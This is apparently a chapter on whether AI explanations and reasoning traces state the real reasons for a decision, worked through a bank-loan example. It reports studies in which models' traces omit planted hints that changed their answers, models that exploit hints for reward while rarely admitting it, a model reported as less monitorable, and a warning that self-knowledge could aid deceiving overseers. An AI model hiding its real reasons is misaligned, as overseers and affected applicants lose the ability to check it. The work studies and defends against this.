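HD-RL training would work in the same way if a company replaced the correct answer in the reward with the answer it wanted readers to give, even a false one. Shu and colleagues mention earlier work by Zhuoyan Li and Ming Yin that used a model of people's behaviour to alter explanations and steer readers towards a chosen decision.

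A bank that rewarded its machine whenever officers made the right decision would face a milder form of this problem. If officers tend to refuse anyone described as "stretched", the machine could learn to use the word for every applicant it predicts will default. The officers' decisions would improve as long as the machine's predictions were good, even if the word did not describe what those predictions were based on.

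## Whether the explanation gives the machine's actual reason

An explanation can improve people's decisions without giving the machine's actual reason, so faithfulness has to be tested separately. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users trust the answers with better-looking highlights, so they make better decisions, although the highlights don't show why the system gave those answers.

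### Two machines and one explanation

Suppose a bank has files on 1,000 past applicants, 300 of whom its officers refused. All 300 would have spent more than 40 percent of their income on repayments and live in a postcode where many borrowers default. Neither is true of the other 700. One machine learns to refuse people above 40 percent, and another learns to refuse people from that postcode. The two machines make the same decisions on all 1,000 files.

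The bank then trains a generator on the officers' notes, using the objective *p*(*e* | *x*, *y*). The officers cited the limit in 270 refusals and something else, such as missed payments, in the other 30. Nobody cited the postcode. The generator reads only the file and the decision, which are the same whichever machine decided, so it gives both machines the same explanations. If it copies the officers perfectly, the result is this:

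| | Income machine | Postcode machine |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals explained by the limit | 270 | 270 |
| Refusals with a true explanation | 270 (90%) | 0 (0%) |

More notes or a better generator wouldn't help. If a generator cites the postcode in a share *q* of refusals, it is right about the postcode machine in a share *q* of cases and about the income machine in at most 1 − *q*. These shares add up to at most 1, so their average can't exceed 50 percent. A generator could escape this limit by writing "your repayments or your postcode", which is true of both machines, but the applicant still wouldn't know which one refused her.

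The argument proves that training on (*x*, *y*, *e*) can't guarantee faithfulness, however good the notes are, but it doesn't prove that any particular explanation is false. A bank that happens to own the income machine gets mostly true explanations, but it can't tell that they are true by reading them.

Two real machines rarely make the same decisions on every file. Suppose a new applicant lives in the postcode, would spend 30 percent of her income on repayments and has never missed a repayment. The income machine approves her and the postcode machine refuses her, so the generator now receives different decisions. But it still can't produce the postcode machine's reason, because no officer wrote that reason down. It will produce the reason officers usually give for refusing someone like her, perhaps that she hasn't been in her job for long.

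Jacovi and Goldberg find that existing tests of faithfulness rely on certain assumptions. One is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way, which seems to rule this example out. Jacovi and Goldberg don't endorse this assumption, and it is much more plausible for all possible files than for the 1,000 in the archive. The two machines give different decisions as soon as someone cuts the second applicant's repayments to 30 percent. Even agreement on every possible file wouldn't prove that two models reason in the same way, since two programs can multiply numbers by different methods and always get the same product. Many tests of faithfulness involve changing the input and checking the decision for this kind of difference.

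### Training the decision and the explanation together

The argument also applies to a joint model, even though the same network produces both *y* and *e*. Its objective, *p*(*y*, *e* | *x*), depends only on the probability the network gives the correct pair. Suppose a network gives the second applicant's refusal a probability of 0.95, and gives the officers' explanation a probability of 0.90 once it has refused her. The pair then has a probability of 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855. A network that uses her repayments for both outputs can reach this figure, but so can one that uses her postcode for the decision and her repayments for the explanation, and the objective scores them equally.

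Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020), in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, also raise the possibility that a large model might learn to decide and to explain equally well without using any shared information for the two tasks. They designed two tests to detect this and applied them to models based on T5, a language model with 220 million weights.

- **Noise.** The researchers added random noise to the numbers that represent the input. If the answers break down at one level of noise and the explanations at another, the two can't be closely connected.
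- **Important words.** They found the words that mattered most to the answer, removed them, retrained the model and checked whether the explanations got worse. They also did the reverse.

The models passed both tests. In one example, a model was asked what people are trying to do when they eat a hamburger with friends. It answered "have fun" and gave a sensible explanation until the noise reached a certain level. At that level, the answer and the explanation both failed, and the model wrote that "a hamburger is a hamburger".

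Wiegreffe and colleagues say that a faithful model must pass these tests but that an unfaithful one may pass too. The split loan network, for example, could pass both. Enough noise would ruin its reading of both the postcode and the repayments. Removing the postcode and retraining might not expose it either, because the retrained network could decide by repayments and lose no accuracy. The tests are weakest when two facts nearly always occur together, which is also when a false explanation is hardest to notice.

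A reasoning model that writes its trace before deciding still has access to the applicant's whole file, so the trace can discuss repayments even when the decision is based on postcode.

### Planting a cue

Researchers can test a trace more directly by adding something to the question that ought not to matter. For example, they could give a model a loan file with and without the remark "The branch manager thinks we should refuse this one." If the model approves the applicant without the remark and refuses her with it, the remark changed the decision, and a faithful trace should mention it. The usual score is

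acknowledgement rate = traces that admit the cue's influence / answers that the cue changed

If the remark changes 50 decisions and 20 of the traces admit this, the rate is 40 percent.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) credits Miles Turpin and colleagues with introducing this kind of test in 2023. They added features to the prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. These features systematically changed the models' answers, but the models' reasoning never mentioned them.

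Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), which Young also summarises, reports the best-known results for reasoning models. The researchers planted six kinds of hint in multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent. Reasoning traces that left out the hint were longer than those that acknowledged it, so a long trace is not evidence of a faithful one. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers raised the rates only modestly before they levelled off. When reinforcement learning taught models to exploit hints to earn reward, they mentioned doing so less than 2 percent of the time.

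Young repeated the test on 12 models whose weights are public. Each model answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each of the six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 runs.

| | Acknowledgement rate |
|---|---|
| Lowest model (Seed-1.6-Flash) | 39.7% |
| Highest model (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale) | 89.9% |
| Consistency hints, all models | 35.5% |
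| Sycophancy hints, all models | 53.9% |

The model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did. The highest rate is much higher than the 2025 figures but still leaves about one changed answer in ten unexplained. Sycophancy hints appeal to a model's tendency to agree with people, and any system that reads a manager's remarks along with the file will encounter many such hints.

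The percentages depend heavily on who or what judges the traces. When Young applied three automatic methods to the same 10,276 cases, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. On sycophancy hints, agreement between methods was as low as κ = 0.06, barely better than chance. A ten-point gap between two studies may therefore come from differences in how they judged the traces.

Young also searched for keywords about the hint and found them in about 87.5 percent of the traces but only 28.6 percent of the final answers. Young takes this as evidence that models recognise a hint's influence and systematically suppress it in their answers. That claim goes further than the data, because a trace can mention a hint without admitting its influence, and a short answer leaves out most of the trace anyway. The gap still matters to an applicant who sees only the letter.

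A model's explanations may also reveal some influences more often than others. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers of DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles, in which the model's explanations acknowledged harmful hints 94.6 percent of the time and helpful ones less than 2 percent of the time. A bank that tested only obviously improper cues could therefore get a reassuring result even if the model's explanations omit its ordinary shortcuts.

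### What a missing cue means

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a trace can be faithful without mentioning the hint. The argument has some merit, since every explanation leaves things out. A model might work through a question, find two plausible answers and choose between them because of the hint. A trace that omitted the hint could still describe most of that process accurately. For oversight, however, the omitted part may be the one that matters. If the manager's remark was the only difference between approval and refusal, a trace that omits it is of little use to the applicant's lawyer, even if the rest is accurate.

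Planted cues are also artificial, and a model could learn to report them without becoming more honest about anything else. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) instead looks for contradictions in models' answers to ordinary questions. A model can be asked whether A is less than B, and separately whether B is greater than A. If it answers "yes" to one and "no" to the other, at least one line of reasoning must be wrong, and the model may have favoured an answer before it began reasoning. Models trained to reason at length did better than others on such tests but were not entirely faithful.

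OpenAI reports in its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra that the model is less monitorable than its predecessor, meaning that its misbehaviour is harder to detect by reading its reasoning.

### Interfering with the reasoning

Another kind of test changes the trace but keeps the question the same. Researchers cut the trace short, insert a mistake into it or remove it altogether, then check whether the model still gives the same answer. If it does, the answer may not have depended on the trace.

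*Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) examines a 2023 study by Lanham and colleagues that used this method. On their measure, models became more faithful up to 13 billion weights and less faithful beyond that. The measure may partly reflect accuracy, as the later paper's title suggests, so the result may not mean that people who need honest reasoning should avoid the most capable models. A model that can divide 1,080 by 2,400 without writing out the steps will refuse the second applicant with or without a trace, but the trace can still give its real reason.

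A model can also detect an inserted mistake and recover from it. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) cites Parcalabescu and Frank's more general objection that existing tests measure whether a model's outputs are consistent, not how the model works inside. The same objection applies to the planted-cue test.

Different tests can therefore give different results for the same model. Sun argues that no single metric is enough for every task, and her thesis includes a framework for testing how reliable the faithfulness metrics are.

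### Predicting the next decision

The most encouraging evidence comes from a test of simulatability in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026). The test is based on the principle that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do with similar inputs. Mayne, Kang and colleagues note that older tests rely on tricking models or catching them in errors, which becomes harder as models improve.

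They used 18 language models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, and seven sets of yes-or-no decisions. One task was to say whether a patient has heart disease, and another was to say whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The test has four steps:

1. The model decides a case and explains its decision.
2. The researchers pick a real case from the same dataset that differs in at most two features.
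3. A second model predicts the first model's decision on the new case, once without the explanation and once with it.
4. The researchers compare both predictions with what the first model actually decides.

They call their measure normalised simulatability gain:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictions are right 70 percent of the time without explanations and 79 percent with them, the gain is 0.09 / 0.30, which means the explanations corrected 30 percent of the mistakes.

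All 18 models had a positive gain, from 11 to 37 percent. Using the reasoning traces in place of the explanations written for users led to the same conclusion. So the explanations contain information about how the models decide, though most of the mistakes remained.

Mayne and colleagues also compared each model's explanations with those of other models that had made the same decision on the case. The model's own explanations were more helpful, even when the other model was more capable. This bears on the two-machines argument because it suggests that a model explaining itself has some information about its own criteria. An outside model, such as a generator trained on officers' notes, has only *x* and *y* and must guess the reason.

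About 5 to 15 percent of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that they led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue straight, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It chose to continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, which would again kill the four men. Most failures were less troubling. In the income task, changes to a person's education or occupation made misleading explanations more likely, while changes to sex, race or age made no difference. Mayne and colleagues think the models mostly had trouble putting complicated criteria into words.

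The postcode machine could pass this test with a false explanation. Using real cases keeps the comparisons realistic, but it doesn't separate facts that occur together in the data. In the bank's 1,000 files, everyone with repayments above 40 percent lives in the postcode, and nobody else does. Someone who reads "repayments above the limit" could therefore predict every decision the machine makes on those files, and the explanation would get a perfect score. Showing that it is false requires a file that isn't in the archive, with high repayments and a different address.

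### The case for rationalisation

Ehsan and colleagues say openly in their Frogger research that their method trades accuracy for speed. They defend the trade by arguing that people communicate well by giving plausible motives, even when those motives don't correspond to any conscious step in their decisions. Non-experts can understand such reasons immediately, and the researchers suggest adding more technical explanations where someone needs them.

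Human explainers rationalise, as the experiments with stockings and switched photographs showed. Wiegreffe and colleagues quote the developers of an earlier joint model, who conceded that "much like humans", their model might make up a reasonable-sounding explanation. On this view, it would be unfair to demand a machine's actual reason for a decision when no loan officer can provide theirs.

The defence works when the reader can check the explanation as an argument for the conclusion, without knowing where it came from. A maths tutor's explanation of 15 − 6 is good if it is correct and the child understands it, whatever made the tutor choose it. The defence also works when little depends on the explanation, as in Frogger.

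It fails when the reader wants to know about the machine. The refused applicant is one such reader, because she may spend a year paying off her car to get below 40 percent and then receive another refusal from the postcode machine. Anyone overseeing the machine is another. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a bank's machine uses postcodes. She reads an explanation that cites the repayment limit, which the generator would write with probability 0.9 for either machine. By Bayes' rule, the chance that it is the postcode machine is now

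(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.9) = 0.1

She has learned nothing, and reading more explanations wouldn't change that. If she instead lowers the repayments in one file to 30 percent, the postcode machine is certain to refuse again. Suppose the income machine would refuse only 5 percent of the time, for some other reason. If the machine refuses, the probability that it uses postcodes rises from 10 percent to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05), or 69 percent.

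Comparing the machine with people doesn't justify relying on its explanations here. A bank that wants to know whether its officers discriminate by postcode compares refusal rates or sends in matched applications, rather than relying on the officers' notes. If a machine replaces all the officers, any hidden reason it uses also affects every applicant, whereas one officer's hidden reason affects only the applications he handles.

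### Making the decision depend on the explanation

One remedy is to make the machine base its decision only on what its explanation states. One model reads the case and writes an explanation, and a second model decides from that explanation alone. JOEL, the fraud detector that predicts concepts before it decides, works similarly.

Wiegreffe and colleagues measured what is lost by doing this. They used e-SNLI and two versions of a set of commonsense questions, and trained the second model on explanations written by people.

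| What the second model reads | e-SNLI | Commonsense, version 1.0 | Commonsense, version 1.11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and human explanation | 98.7% | 90.4% | 80.8% |
| Human explanation only | 97.7% | 84.8% | 68.6% |
| Model-written explanation only | 89.1% | 53.5% | 45.5% |

Hiding the question lowered accuracy only slightly on e-SNLI, whose annotators were told to write self-contained explanations. It lowered accuracy by up to 12 points on the commonsense questions, because people usually write explanations to accompany a question. "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time" is not much help without the question. Accuracy fell much further when a model wrote the explanations, because that model never learned from the answers and had to infer what to explain. A current model would write better explanations than T5, but the human-written commonsense explanations would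 still leave out whatever their writers took for granted.

Even with this design, the explanation may not give the actual reason for a decision. If the first model writes "repayments too high" about everyone from a certain postcode, the second model refuses them because of that sentence, but the first model wrote it because of their postcode. A program that checks stated figures against the file would prevent this, but it couldn't check a claim like "the applicant seems unreliable".

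Young describes a stricter version by Lyu and colleagues, in which a model translates the question into computer code and the code produces the answer. Anyone can then check how the code reached its result. This suits the 40 percent rule well, but it doesn't work for open-ended questions that can't be turned into code, and the model can still mistranslate the question.

### Rewarding explanations that predict behaviour

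Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, turn the prediction test into a training method. A trace earns a reward if it allows another model, the simulator, to predict what the model does when the input changes. In simplified form, with *f* for the model and *x*′ for the changed input,

reward = 1 if the simulator's prediction from *x*, *y* and *e* equals *f*(*x*′), and 0 otherwise

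This breaks the tie between the two loan machines. Let *x*′ be the second applicant's file with her repayments lowered to 30%. A simulator that reads "above the limit of 40%" predicts approval. The income machine approves her, so its explanation scores 1, while the postcode machine refuses her, so the same explanation scores 0.

Hase and Potts mostly used planted cues, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is X". The model answers each question with and without the cue. If its trace misleads the simulator, the model rewrites the trace to state the cue's influence, and training favours the new trace over the old one. A trace that attributes the answer to a cue that made no difference also misleads the simulator, so the model can't succeed by always saying the cue influenced it. The model may still follow the cue as long as its trace reflects this.

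They scored the simulator with a measure that balances both kinds of mistake:

score = √(share of influenced answers detected × share of uninfluenced answers cleared)

If the simulator detects 50 percent of the influenced answers and correctly identifies 90 percent of the others as uninfluenced, the score is √(0.5 × 0.9), or 67 percent. Training raised the score by about 35 points for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. It worked better than telling the model about the test in the prompt or having it reason for longer. In one comparison, the new method raised the score by 27 points, while an earlier method, which trains models on traces rewritten to mention the cue, raised it by 5. Larger models gained more from the training, although they were no more faithful before it.

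The improvement was much smaller for ordinary changes to a question, such as replacing "most" with "least" or asking about a different substance, where the simulator's accuracy rose by only 2 points. The training also did not carry over to cues against an answer. A model that had learned to report its reasons in general should have done well in both cases, so this one probably learned something narrower about cues in favor of an answer.

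For a bank, this means the changed files have to cover the influences it worries about. Someone must suspect the postcode before they think to change it. They won't get that idea from the officers' notes, but they will from a list of everything in the file.

### Training models to report measured causes

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) replace the human explanation in the training data with the result of an experiment on the model. In one of their setups, the model answers a multiple-choice question that ends with "Hint: B". The researchers remove the hint and run the model again. If its answer changes, the correct explanation is that, without the hint, the answer would change to the new one. They then fine-tune a copy of the model to give this explanation without running the experiment.

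In a second setup, the researchers changed the model's internal values. A model completes "Paris is the capital of" with "France". They take some of the numbers the network computes for "Rome is the capital of", insert them into the run about Paris, and check whether the answer becomes "Italy". The explainer has to predict the outcome. The table shows how often explanations of Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, were exactly right.

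| Explainer | Removing the hint | Swapping internal values |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 8.9% | 5.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 58.1% | 54.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 83.4% | 64.0% |

Without training, Qwen predicted that the hint had made a difference only 8.6 percent of the time, although the researchers had chosen the questions so that the hint mattered in about half the cases. After training, Qwen explained its own behavior better than Llama could explain it. Like the study by Mayne and colleagues, this result suggests that a model has some access to its own workings that an outsider lacks. Llama's 58 percent shows that an outsider can still learn a good deal about how another model responds to hints.

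In a third setup, the task was to explain what a given internal feature represents. The trained explainer again beat the alternatives. It reached most of its final performance with 0.8 percent of the training data, which matters because measuring what goes on inside a model takes a lot of resources.

These explanations are short reports about small models that answer without a reasoning trace, and they have little in common with an officer's note. A report might say, for example, that the answer would change to C. The experiments behind the reports can also be wrong or incomplete, and training then teaches the model to repeat the error. Fine-tuning changes only the copy that explains, so it no longer exactly matches the model that decides. Li and colleagues say that people must always check such reports against more rigorous methods when the stakes are high. They also warn that a model that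 understands itself better might become better at deceiving its overseers.

Still, the method addresses the two-machines problem directly, because the same experiment gives different results for the income machine and the postcode machine. A bank could combine the method with the officers' patterns. The notes would supply the form "X exceeds limit L, which brings risk R", and the machine could use that form only if lowering X below L changed the decision.

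That rule would need care with the fifth applicant, who would spend 48 percent of her income on repayments and also missed two payments. Suppose the machine refuses anyone with either problem. It would still refuse her if only her repayments were lowered or only the missed payments were deleted, so neither fact appears to matter when tested alone. It would approve her only if both changed. Testing every combination would reveal this, but a file with 12 facts has 4,095 combinations, so the bank would have to choose which ones to try.
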